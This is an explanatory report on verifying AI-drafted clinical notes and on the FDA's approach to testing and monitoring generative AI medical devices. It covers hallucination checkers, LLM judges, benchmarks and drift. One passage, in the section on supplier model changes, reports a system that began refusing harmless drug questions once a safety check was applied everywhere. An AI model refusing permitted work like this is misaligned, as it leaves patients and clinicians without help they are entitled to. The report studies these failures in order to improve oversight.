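A reviewer who read only the flagged notes and corrected every real error would reduce the number of faulty notes from 50 to 10 by reading 135 notes instead of 1,000. But seven in ten of those notes would contain no fabrication. The share of flags that are right is:

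p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of notes with a fabrication, s is the share of those that the checker catches, and f is the share of clean notes that it wrongly flags. Cutting false alarms from 10% to 2% of clean notes raises the share of flags that are correct from 30% to 68%. That share falls when fewer drafts contain fabrications. If only 10 notes in 1,000 contain one, the original checker raises 8 correct flags and 99 false ones, so about one flag in 13 is correct. A hospital that installs a better drafting model may therefore need a better checker.

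False alarms add up within a note. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of sound claims and its errors are independent, a note with 30 sound claims has a 26% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99^30).

### Answers that change when the question is repeated

Software can look for signs that a model is guessing even when it has no reference to consult. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, asked models the same question several times and measured how much the meaning of the answers varied. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a different one, KRAS G12D.

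The method first groups answers that mean the same thing, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. It puts two answers together if each implies the other. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the simplest version of the calculation. If |C_k| of the K answers fall into group k, then:

p_k = |C_k| / K

semantic entropy = − Σ p_k log p_k

If all ten answers about sotorasib name G12C, the entropy is zero. If six name G12C and four name G12D, it is 0.67 (with natural logarithms), and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. Software can withhold an answer or look for a reference when the entropy exceeds a chosen limit.

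Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, including one set on life sciences. When a wrong answer was compared with a right one, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong answer 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a measure based on exact wording and 50% expected by chance. The models tested, such as LLaMA 2, are now old.

Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that a model makes every time. If all ten answers give the same outdated dose, the entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and use the method only for errors that vary at random. It can also raise false alarms. For example, when some answers gave a full date and others only the year, the program classified the model as uncertain. A dose is therefore worth looking up when the answers disagree, but their agreement is no evidence that it meets a clinical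 standard.

### Guarantees for the claims that remain

A checker that gives each claim a confidence score still needs a cutoff. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, set it with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers. They delete doubtful claims so that what remains is entirely correct with a chosen probability:

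P(every remaining claim is correct) ≥ 1 − α

To set the cutoff, people first mark the claims in n sample answers as right or wrong. A program scores each claim, for example by counting how many of five fresh answers repeat it. For each sample answer, it finds the lowest cutoff at which every claim it keeps is correct. It then sorts these n cutoffs from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. In later answers, it deletes every claim that scores below this cutoff.

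With 50 samples and α = 0.2, the position is 51 × 0.8 = 40.8, so the program takes the 41st cutoff. If the new question comes from the same source as the samples, the cutoff it needs is equally likely to fall in any of 51 positions among theirs. The chance that it is no higher than the 41st is therefore 41/51, just over the guaranteed 80%.

For short biographies written by GPT-4, the method raised the share of fully correct answers from under a third to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. For mathematics problems, it raised that share by about 15 percentage points and removed about a tenth of the claims. A student may still struggle to follow a worked solution with a step missing.

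Deleting claims is riskier in medicine. If a model's confidence is high for a dose but lower for the warning that goes with it, the method may keep the dose and drop the warning. The shortened answer would count as correct, although it would be more dangerous than the original.

The guarantee is also an average over similar questions, so it does not cover each patient separately. A cutoff set on routine clinic letters may fail in intensive care. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies related methods to medical questions. One of these methods limits the share of false claims among the claims that are kept.

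Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, keep the whole draft and flag doubtful sentences for a clinician. Their program uses n sample summaries to choose the cutoff that raises the fewest flags while meeting this condition:

(summaries with an unflagged hallucination + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 350 samples and a target of α = 0.15, at most 51 samples may contain a hallucination that the program failed to flag. This target still allows about one summary in seven to reach the reader with an unflagged hallucination, which might be acceptable in a literature digest but hardly in a list of discharge medicines. A hospital can choose a stricter target if it accepts more flags.

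Bedi and colleagues tested CARE on four kinds of clinical text and on biomedical articles. It flagged 8% to 24% of summary sentences and caught 83% to 95% of the hallucinated ones. These figures imply that between a fifth and a half of the flagged sentences were hallucinated. An alternative method that withholds the whole of any doubtful summary met the same target but withheld 28% to 84% of the summaries.

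GPT-5 supplied the labels used to set the cutoffs, and the smaller GPT-5-mini did the checking, so the two models may miss the same errors. On 46 documents that clinicians also labelled, CARE flagged 88% of the sentences the clinicians considered hallucinated. But when the researchers deliberately added labelling errors that matched the checker's mistakes, the share of hospital discharge summaries with an unflagged hallucination rose to 27%, above the 15% target. Using clinicians' labels to set the cutoffs would avoid this dependence on GPT-5, but would take up their time.

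### A second model as judge

Most of these checkers rely on a language model's judgement at some step. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement between language models acting as judges and human experts in many settings, but agreement varied widely between tasks.

AI judges seem to do best on narrow comparisons. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports one study in which they agreed closely with people on clinical summaries. In another, their ratings differed substantially from those of more than 400 physicians on the same real cases. A third tested five judges, and even the best reproduced human ratings on only some of 11 criteria. *AI Consilium* concludes that developers should validate a judge separately for each criterion. A judge that checks facts well may be poor at assessing whether a treatment is appropriate.

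AI judges can also be too lenient. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated 61 of 88 conversations about cancer treatment as strong, while medically trained annotators settled on 42. The judge matched at least one of the two annotators 86% of the time, but this is an easy test. On safety guidance, the annotators agreed with each other only 57% of the time, so either of two ratings would often count as a match.

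A model used to check another model's output may make the same errors, even if a different company built it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The overlap was larger between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Models that graded other models' answers tended to overrate those weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they had also chosen.

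Using a different type of judge does not necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are designed to return verdicts. The language models also made nearly all of the confident errors that one of the decision models made.

Adding checkers helps less when they miss the same fabrications. In the example with 1,000 notes, the first checker missed 10 of the 50 fabrications. A second checker that caught 80% of those 10 would leave two, but one that repeated half of the first checker's misses would leave five. In either case, the second checker would also add false alarms.

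Shared errors probably do less damage when the judge is given the source. Even if both models learned the same outdated dose, a judge that must compare the dose with the current drug label can catch the error if it reads the label correctly.

### Missing information

VeriFact does not test for omissions, as Chung and colleagues acknowledge, because an omission leaves no claim to check. Asking a judge whether anything is missing works badly as a remedy.

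*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight versions of an LLM judge would score a faulty clinical note below a correct one. The notes in each pair differed by one fact, which had been removed, added or altered in the faulty note. Random guessing would rank the pair correctly half the time. The judges did so 79% to 94% of the time for added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% of the time for omissions. When shown a single note, no version flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than complete ones.

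These judges answered without extended reasoning, to keep costs close to those of commercial products. A Gemini judge did somewhat better on single notes, catching about a fifth of the omissions with few false alarms. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites an earlier test in which a judge's verdicts on missing content matched people's 89% of the time. Simple agreement can be high when few answers have anything missing, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

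Fox and colleagues argue that an open question about missing information gives the model no text to examine. They got better results by having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. A version that did this in separate steps caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Another version used a single prompt, at roughly a tenth of the cost, and caught 36.9% while wrongly flagging 6.2%.

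Most omissions still went undetected. In the University of California pilot, physicians reported omissions in 18% of drafts. At that rate, 180 of 1,000 notes would have an omission, and the single prompt would find about 66 of them, miss 114 and raise about 51 false alarms. These figures are rough because Fox and colleagues found that cutoffs set on their test notes did not carry over to notes from commercial scribes. Both versions also failed when a fact was missing from its proper section but appeared elsewhere in the note. Fox's company, Composo, uses a judge of this kind in its evaluation service, although he and his colleagues report that judge's poor results along with the others.

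CARE shows the clinician source sentences that seem important but missing from the summary. It showed 29% of the transcript for short consultations and 66% of the record, or about 236 sentences, for long hospital stays. For those long stays, the clinician would have to read most of the record that the summary was supposed to replace.

Three clinicians tried CARE in 75 reviews. They highlighted 50.4% of the omissions without it. When they used it, 79.0% were either highlighted by a clinician or shown by CARE, and the reviews took no longer. But it is unclear whether the summaries improved. In an automated comparison, editing fixed a similar share of omissions with and without CARE, and clinicians corrected flagged hallucinations about as often as unflagged ones.

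### A model that talks and a protocol that decides

Developers can avoid some of these checks by keeping the language model out of the clinical decision. UpDoc, a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes, appears to work this way. Patients report their blood sugar, meals, symptoms and insulin doses by voice, chat or keypad, and the app tells them how much insulin to take next.

According to UpDoc's clearance records (FDA, December 2025), the app bases its instructions solely on a protocol set by the prescriber. The prescriber chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. A single adjustment cannot exceed 20% unless the prescriber decides otherwise. If a patient reports a symptom that the protocol does not cover, the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

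The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists a Conversation Service and a separate Clinical Service. The FDA also approved a plan for later changes that requires the dosing logic to remain deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose.

The regulatory consultancy Innolitics points out in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that the FDA's public records do not identify a language model. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) attributes the description of UpDoc as the first cleared medical software with patient-facing language models to the company's June 2026 announcement. Innolitics was unsure whether the announcement concerned the December clearance or a newer one, but HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) connects it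 to the December clearance. The records confirm that a protocol determines the dose, but the information about the language model's role comes from the company.

With this design, a model cannot invent a dose, but it can pass incorrect facts to the protocol. Suppose the target range is 80 to 130 mg/dL and a patient says "115", but the app records 150. The protocol may then raise a dose that should have stayed the same. If the dose is 20 units, the 20% limit would cap the next one at 24, but three such increases in a row could still raise it to almost 35 units (20 × 1.2³). Asking the patient to confirm each number would reduce the risk, as would taking readings directly from a glucose meter, which the app can also do.

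UpDoc submitted tests of its software, cybersecurity and usability, but did no clinical testing for the clearance. The FDA relied on the app's similarity to an older insulin calculator. The FDA's records don't show how often the app misrecords what patients say, which may now be the most important error to measure.

Checking each output against a clinical standard suits tasks for which a clinician can write down the rules in advance. The NOHARM study used questions that doctors had asked specialists about puzzling cases, and these were so varied that nobody could write a complete protocol for them.

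### When the standard itself is the problem

A checker can only be as reliable as the reference it uses. VeriFact treats everything in a patient's record as true, so once the London man's practice had saved the false diagnosis, it would probably have approved a summary saying he had diabetes. Chung and colleagues note that an error can remain in earlier notes even after a doctor corrects it in a later one. If a patient is new to a hospital, the record is nearly empty, and VeriFact labels most true statements as "not addressed".

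Notes written by clinicians are not a reliable reference either. Fox and colleagues compared 98 reference notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Most often, the note left out a fact. Not all of these were mistakes, since a concise note may omit some facts for good reason. But a developer who scores an AI note against such a reference will penalise it for correct content that the reference omits or gets wrong.

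A checker whose library still contains last year's edition of a guideline will reject a treatment that the new edition recommends and approve one that the new edition has dropped. Storing the date and version with every passage makes an outdated edition easier to notice, but someone still has to replace it promptly.

Guidelines can also conflict, especially for patients with several conditions. The man with cholangitis also had atrial fibrillation, for which doctors often prescribe a blood thinner to prevent strokes. He was due in four weeks for another bile duct procedure, which can cause bleeding, so his doctors might need to pause the drug. A checker that retrieved only the guidance on atrial fibrillation could reject a sensible plan to pause the blood thinner. A safer checker would also retrieve the guidance on the procedure, show the conflict and leave the decision to a doctor.

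Some patients do not fit the guideline at all, perhaps because they are much older or sicker than the people in the trials behind it, and their doctor may have good reasons to depart from it. Software that blocks every departure would prevent appropriate care. Letting the doctor override a rule and record the reason would allow others to examine the decision later.

When a standard doesn't cover a statement, strict checking can treat sound reasoning as an error. A doctor may write "dehydration" after a patient describes a dry mouth and dark urine, although nobody used the word. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) warns that a judge that counts every unanchored statement as a hallucination will flag legitimate medical inferences and inflate the error rate. But accepting any plausible inference would let fabrications through, so it is better to mark inferences as such and ask the clinician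 to confirm them.

The open web is a poor substitute for a clinical standard. Researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada asked six chatbots about stem cell treatments for autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy. SFU News' *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that 23.4% of the 5,025 links in the answers led to businesses selling treatments, while only 3.7% led to government and other public institutions. The share of commercial links ranged from 0.8% for Grok to 53% for Meta's Llama, with Claude at 4%, ChatGPT at 24% and Gemini at 28%.

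About one in six of the commercial links led to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for people with autism, although none of the questions mentioned it. The researchers believe that these clinics had published pages about stem cells just to appear in search results.

A chatbot may repeat a clinic's claim that stem cells help children with autism. A checker that compares the claim with the clinic's own page will mark it "supported". The checker can avoid this error by accepting only sources on an approved list, such as current guidelines and drug labels. Those sources will not cover many of the questions people ask, so the checker also needs a way to tell users when it has found no answer.

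## Testing a clinical system before release and monitoring it afterwards

A company can test an ordinary dose calculator almost completely because it takes a few numbers within fixed ranges and always gives the same dose for the same numbers. It cannot test a medical chatbot as thoroughly, because patients can type more sentences than anyone could try in advance, and the same sentence can produce different answers.

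No exam covers every patient a doctor will meet, so examiners test a sample of skills, and new doctors then work under supervision. The FDA applied the same idea to software in a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which describes a whole testing programme, from the first trial runs to monitoring after release. The FDA published the paper to gather early views, not as guidance or a proposed rule, and received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The paper leaves open whether the agency already has the legal authority to act on it.

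### How much testing a product needs

The FDA's paper classifies each function of a product by the activity it performs and the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a function can inform without directing anyone (a score for the risk of future heart disease), direct the user to act (a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care), act under a clinician's supervision, or act entirely on its own. The potential harm ranges from limited to severe. For example, software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

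Advice can also carry high risk. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the FDA's grid, while advising people whether to go to hospital for chest pain or how to adjust long-acting insulin ranks high.

A hypothetical chatbot tells adults with type 2 diabetes how many units of long-acting insulin to inject each evening. Unlike UpDoc, it uses the language model to work out the dose. It directs action because patients inject what it recommends, and an overdose can cause seizures, coma or death. Adding "talk to your doctor" to every answer would not lower its position, since the FDA would look at what the output leads people to do. Its position may be even higher because patients are less able than clinicians to recognise a wrong dose. If the same model controlled an insulin pump, it would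 move to the autonomous end of the activity axis.

A single conversation can also move from general information to a specific treatment decision. A patient may start by asking what long-acting insulin is and finish by asking whether to take 24 or 28 units tonight. The FDA is therefore considering risk across realistic conversations as well as in single answers.

The chatbot's maker cannot tell from the grid how much evidence it needs. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has not set a level of scrutiny for each region of the grid or linked the grid to the three existing classes of medical device.

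### Ten elements of a benchmark

The company would first benchmark the product by running it through large sets of prepared cases, without involving patients. The FDA proposes ten elements to test, and the company would test those that suit its product's use and risk. The right-hand column applies them to the imaginary insulin chatbot.

| Element | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | A patient feels sweaty and confused after an injection. The chatbot must urge immediate action, but it must not send everyone with a slightly high reading to hospital |
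| Staying within scope | A user asks for a child's dose, or claims that a doctor has lifted the dose limit |
| Expressing uncertainty and deferring | Two glucose meters disagree, so the chatbot should not give a confident dose |
| Clinical knowledge | The patient has developed kidney failure, which can lower the need for insulin |
| Gathering information | The chatbot asks about missed doses before it recommends a higher one |
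| Calculation | It converts 7 mmol/L to 126 mg/dL and questions a reading of 1,150 |
| Communication | A patient who reads poorly can tell which insulin to take and when |
| Robustness | Ten wordings of the same question produce the same dose |
| Performance across groups | It hears "fifteen" and "fifty" correctly in different accents |
| Acting safely with tools | If it can order insulin, it waits for a person's approval |

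The company would have to test the finished product, including its prompts, search tools and safety filters, because the same model can perform very differently in two products. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on the HealthBench Professional benchmark alone and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

The company would also set its methods and pass marks in advance, so that it could not lower a pass mark after seeing the results. The judges of the answers should be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model. Innolitics reports that the FDA would also apply this to language models acting as judges. If the insulin chatbot ran on GPT-6, the judge could be another company's model but not one of OpenAI's, though models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

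The FDA does not explain how a company should set its pass marks. Lenz (2026) argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that this question should come before any discussion of how to assess risk.

### From old records to a clinical trial

Prepared cases do not show how a product performs with real users, so the FDA would add what it calls clinical confirmation. The FDA lists five forms of this, in increasing order of rigour and exposure to patients. Not every product would need the most rigorous form.

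The company could start with a retrospective evaluation of the insulin chatbot. The chatbot would recommend doses based on a clinic's messages and glucose readings from last year, and specialists would compare those doses with what they would have advised. This puts nobody at risk, but those patients were writing to a nurse, and people may write differently to a chatbot.

In a shadow deployment, the chatbot would receive a working clinic's messages as they arrived, while the staff decided every dose without seeing its answers. This would show how it handles missing readings and misspelt drug names, but not what patients would do with its advice.

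Trained actors could play patients to test how a chatbot handles a conversation. For example, an actor might reveal that she skipped dinner only if the chatbot asks. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, models did much better when given the full written scenario than in conversation with people, so testing with written cases alone can overstate how well a chatbot performs.

Clinicians could then judge the chatbot's answers in real cases, with or without knowing where each answer came from. The most rigorous test is a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial, in which patients follow the chatbot's doses and researchers count episodes of dangerously low blood sugar.

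IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* reports that UpDoc's founders had led a randomised trial at Stanford of a voice assistant that adjusted long-acting insulin, but the FDA cleared the app based on its similarity to an older calculator. Such a comparison would mean little for the imaginary chatbot, because it has no fixed dosing rules.

Officials do not seem to count UpDoc as a generative AI device. After the discussion paper appeared, a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised any such device.

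### Compared with whom?

Often more than one dose is reasonable. If five specialists recommended 22, 22, 24, 24 and 26 units for the same patient, a recommendation of 24 would be reasonable but one of 40 would not. For open-ended outputs like this, the FDA suggests comparing the product with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice" (quoted from the paper in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices*, 2026).

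A chatbot can pass one of these standards and fail another. If the panel disagrees with 5% of the median clinician's doses and 4% of the chatbot's, the chatbot passes the comparison with the clinician but would fail a rule that allowed disagreement in only 2% of cases. The result of the comparison also depends on whether the clinicians are general practitioners or diabetes specialists.

According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA also asks whether a device should sometimes be compared with the care patients would get without it. A patient who would otherwise wait three months for an appointment might benefit from a chatbot that is slightly worse than a specialist. If a nurse approves each dose, the nurse and the chatbot should be tested together.

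### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose testers try the insulin chatbot on 300 cases and find no harmful answer. The true rate may still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 tests without a harmful answer, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is under 1%, and after 3,000, that it is under 0.1%. One harmful answer in 3,000 tests raises the limit to about 0.16%, and three raise it to about 0.26%.

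A rate of 0.1% sounds low, but general chatbots answer a very large number of health questions. If each of the 40 million people who consult ChatGPT about health every day asked one question, the totals would be:

| Share of answers that are harmful | Harmful answers a day | Clean tests needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 40,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 4,000 | 30,000 |
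| One in a million | 40 | 3 million |

Many of these answers would not injure anyone, because people ignore advice or ask someone else. Clinicians could not do the testing in the last row, because judging 3 million answers at two and a half minutes each would take 125,000 hours, or more than 60 years of full-time work. A language model could judge them faster, but if it detected only half of the harmful answers, the upper limit would double to 6/n.

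The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests are independent. The triage test of ChatGPT Health presented 60 cases in 16 variations each, which makes 960 responses, but a model that misjudges one version of a case will often misjudge the others. Statisticians adjust for this with a correlation ρ between answers to the same case:

effective number of tests = (cases × variations) / (1 + (variations − 1) × ρ)

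If ρ were 0.5, the 960 responses would count as only about 113 independent tests. If all 960 had been clean, the upper limit would then have been 2.7%, rather than the 0.3% that applies if the responses were independent.

A random sample of patients' messages may contain too few emergencies to show whether a chatbot answers them safely. If 1% of messages describe severe low blood sugar, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them. Even if the chatbot answers all 3,000 safely, its true rate of harmful answers to such messages could be almost 10%. The company should therefore test far more emergencies than a random sample would contain, then weight the results by how common each kind of message is.

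Published safety figures have similar margins of error. Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, reports that physicians rated GPT-6 Astra 99% clinically safe across 325 simulated medical inbox tasks. If about three tasks were unsafe, the 95% upper limit on the unsafe rate is 2.4%. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*, physicians tried the product in 6,924 conversations from their daily work before its release and rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate. If they rated one response per conversation, about 28 responses failed, and the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.55%. Some of those 28 may have been inaccurate but not dangerous.

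Comparing a chatbot with clinicians also requires large samples. If both make harmful errors in 2% of cases, the company needs roughly 2,400 answers from each to have an 80% chance of showing that the chatbot's harmful error rate is no more than one percentage point higher. The FDA has not decided how companies should choose sample sizes and has asked for advice.

### Health benchmarks and their scores

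OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is the best-known public test of medical chatbots. OpenAI and 262 doctors from 60 countries wrote its 5,000 realistic medical conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. GPT-4.1, a language model, grades the chatbots' answers against medical criteria, and its grades matched doctors' grades about as often as doctors' grades matched each other. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o scored 32.0 and the later o3 scored 59.8.

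HealthBench Professional followed in 2026, with 525 tasks from clinicians' conversations with chatbots. Each task has its own criteria, and an answer gains points for what it should contain and loses points for faults. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, give the formula:

score = points earned, after deductions / total points available

The benchmark averages the scores from all tasks, usually on a scale of 0 to 100. Suppose the criteria for an insulin question offer 20 points and deduct 8 for an unsafe dose. An answer that earns 18 points but includes an unsafe dose scores 10 out of 20, or 50. Physicians who answered the benchmark's questions with unlimited time and internet access averaged 43.7. A dangerous answer can therefore score above the physicians' average, and a model's average score does not show how many such answers it gives.

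*InclusionMed* (2026), an open evaluation project, tested 22 recent models on HealthBench Professional and four other benchmarks. Its overall index is the average score across all five benchmarks. The other columns show how the five models with the highest index scored on parts of HealthBench Professional.

| Model | Overall index | Clinical decisions | Safety and ethics | Medical calculation | Patient communication |
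|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.1 | 52.8 | 51.0 | 54.0 | 64.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 48.4 | 69.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48.9 | 57.5 | 48.4 | 51.1 | 68.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45.1 | 63.6 | 62.5 | 56.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.5 | 62.9 | 59.9 | 51.8 | 78.5 |

An index near 50 does not mean half of a model's medical answers are wrong. Two of the other benchmarks have a model work through patient records or administrative systems and count a case as a success only if every required check passes.

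The best model also depends on the task. GPT-6 Astra leads in every HealthBench Professional column of the table but is fourth overall. Among the ten models with the highest index, patient communication was the strongest category, and medical calculation and safety were the weakest. That combination is a poor fit for an insulin chatbot, which could miscalculate a dose and still explain it clearly.

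### Why a high score may mislead

Many medical tests for AI models are now saturated, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum and the tests can no longer rank them. In September 2026, a model from the medical search company OpenEvidence became the first to score 100% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). *InclusionMed* dropped three tests of medical knowledge because they were saturated. It also dropped the original HealthBench because it did not separate models well enough.

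Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions. If a model would get 70% of new questions right but has memorised the answers to 20% of the test, it will score 76% (20% + 80% × 70%). Keeping the questions secret helps prevent this, and the FDA asks whether independent organisations could hold such test sets. InclusionMed keeps its diagnostic test private, but adapted the cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, so a model's training data may include the originals. Usefully, a correct diagnosis does not earn the top grade on this test if the model adds unsupported diagnostic claims.

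Test cases may also not represent the people who will use a product. InclusionMed could identify a country or region for 338 of its 1,034 tasks, and 318 of those were in the United States. None of its five benchmarks mainly tests how well a model helps patients, so the insulin chatbot's maker would have to build much of its own test.

HealthBench Professional deliberately includes hard cases. In about a third of them, physicians were trying to make a model fail. Conversations that were difficult for recent OpenAI models are about 3.5 times as common as in the original pool, according to the benchmark's abstract on Wizwand. Models therefore score lower on it than they would in ordinary use. The selection probably also disadvantages OpenAI's models against rivals, because it did not target the rivals' weak points.

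The benchmark may favour OpenAI in another way, because its standard judge is GPT-5.4. Using GPT-5.4 to judge another OpenAI product would not meet the FDA's idea of independence. Cruz and Rey-Blanco graded their own medical system with two judges, and it scored 62.7 with GPT-5.4 and 65.9 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their system runs on Gemini models, so the second judge was not independent of it.

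The test program affected the score more than the judge did. In 115 of the 525 tasks, the user asks a follow-up question, but a commonly used program passes only the last message to the model. The model might receive "now give me a table of permitted foods" without being told which diet. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco passed on the whole conversation, the score of an earlier version of their system rose from 61.0 to 66.0. That gain is larger than the final version's 3.7-point lead over ChatGPT for Clinicians. Two companies' scores on the same benchmark are therefore hard to compare unless both publish how they ran it.

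### Drift after release

A product that passes every test can get worse later, even if nobody changes the software. Suppose the insulin chatbot gives harmful answers to 0.2% of messages in English and 2% of messages in a language it handles badly. When 5% of messages are in the second language, the overall rate is 0.29%, but it rises to 0.74% if that share grows to 30%. Medicine also changes, and a chatbot that knows only standard insulin may mishandle a question about a product three times as concentrated.

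The FDA describes three ways to watch for drift. The company could repeat its benchmarks on a schedule and after any change to the model. Independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations. Software could also track statistics, such as the share of conversations in which the chatbot raises a dose, and trigger an alarm when one passes a preset level. Repeating an old benchmark would reveal a change in the model, but the company has to examine real messages to detect the arrival of a new group of patients.

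Reviewing samples of conversations is a slow way to detect small changes in the rate of harmful answers. If the rate doubled from 0.5% to 1%, clinicians would need to review roughly 1,600 conversations for an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At 200 reviews a month, that would take about eight months. Reviewing more of the conversations that mention low blood sugar would find dangerous answers sooner.

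The paper's most disputed idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, supports the exchange, arguing that a study before release tests one version of a product in one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. This is reasonable for advice on poison ivy, but for advice on insulin, patients could suffer serious harm during the months it takes to detect a problem.

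The FDA may not go far in this direction. Lenz notes that earlier guidance offered device makers a similar exchange, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept it. The paper assigns monitoring to manufacturers, according to MedTech Dive, although hospitals and others may have a role. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told the outlet that vendors do not always keep their products working well.

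### When a supplier changes the model

Many medical products run on a language model from another company. If the supplier updates the model, an insulin chatbot that uses it may start giving different answers even though the chatbot's maker has changed nothing.

A newer model can make a product worse. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro in part of their system, its score fell by 1.65 points. The new model was an improvement only after they also began to pass on whole conversations. A change intended to improve safety can also make a product worse. When they applied their check for dangerous combinations of drugs and conditions to every task, the score on a 50-case test fell by 13.8 points. The system had started refusing harmless questions that mentioned a drug.

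A company can protect itself from changes to the model by paying for a fixed version or requiring notice of updates in its contract. It can also rerun its tests every night, as Innolitics has proposed. If each night's run had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the company would get about 18 false alarms a year, so it would need a stricter threshold or a second test to confirm each alarm. Comparing answers question by question helps show whether an update has broken something that used to work, but the company first has to measure how often answers change when the model stays the same.

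The FDA can approve a change control plan in advance, which lets a company make the listed changes without a new application. The six categories in UpDoc's plan cover new insulin products, more languages and new ways of entering data, among other things, but not replacing a language model. The FDA's summary states that the updated software must pass 100% of its tests and that imported readings must match manually entered ones exactly. Software with fixed rules can meet these conditions, but a language model's conversation could not, because no finite number of tests can show that its error rate is zero.

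The FDA has proposed a voluntary "master file" for outside models. The model's developer would give the FDA confidential information, which device makers could refer to in their applications with the developer's permission. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this to a gel capsule maker telling the FDA what is in its capsules without revealing the recipe to the drug companies that use them. The file could describe the model's training data, safety filters and known failures in healthcare, and include a commitment to give notice of updates.

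A master file would not authorise a model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its product was safe, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Model developers may also have little reason to file one, since medical devices are a small part of what their models are used for. The commitment to give notice would be the most useful part of the file for the insulin chatbot's maker, because it would tell the maker when to rerun its tests.

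## What the law requires of AI in healthcare

The testing programme in the August discussion paper (FDA, 2026) is not legally binding. Existing laws are narrower. Some require a company to prove that a product is safe before selling it. Others require a professional to review the AI's output, or a clinic to tell patients that it uses AI, and a few ban certain uses of AI entirely.

No single agency governs AI in US healthcare, as noted in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), a California Assembly background paper for legislators. A company's duties depend largely on what it says its product is for, and a doctor's duties vary by state.

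### When software counts as a medical device

US law requires proof before sale only for medical devices. Software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Unless the FDA has exempted that type of device, the maker must show that the device is safe and effective or substantially equivalent to one already on the market. UpDoc took the equivalence route with its insulin app. A company that sells an unauthorised device risks a warning letter, seizure of the product or a court order.

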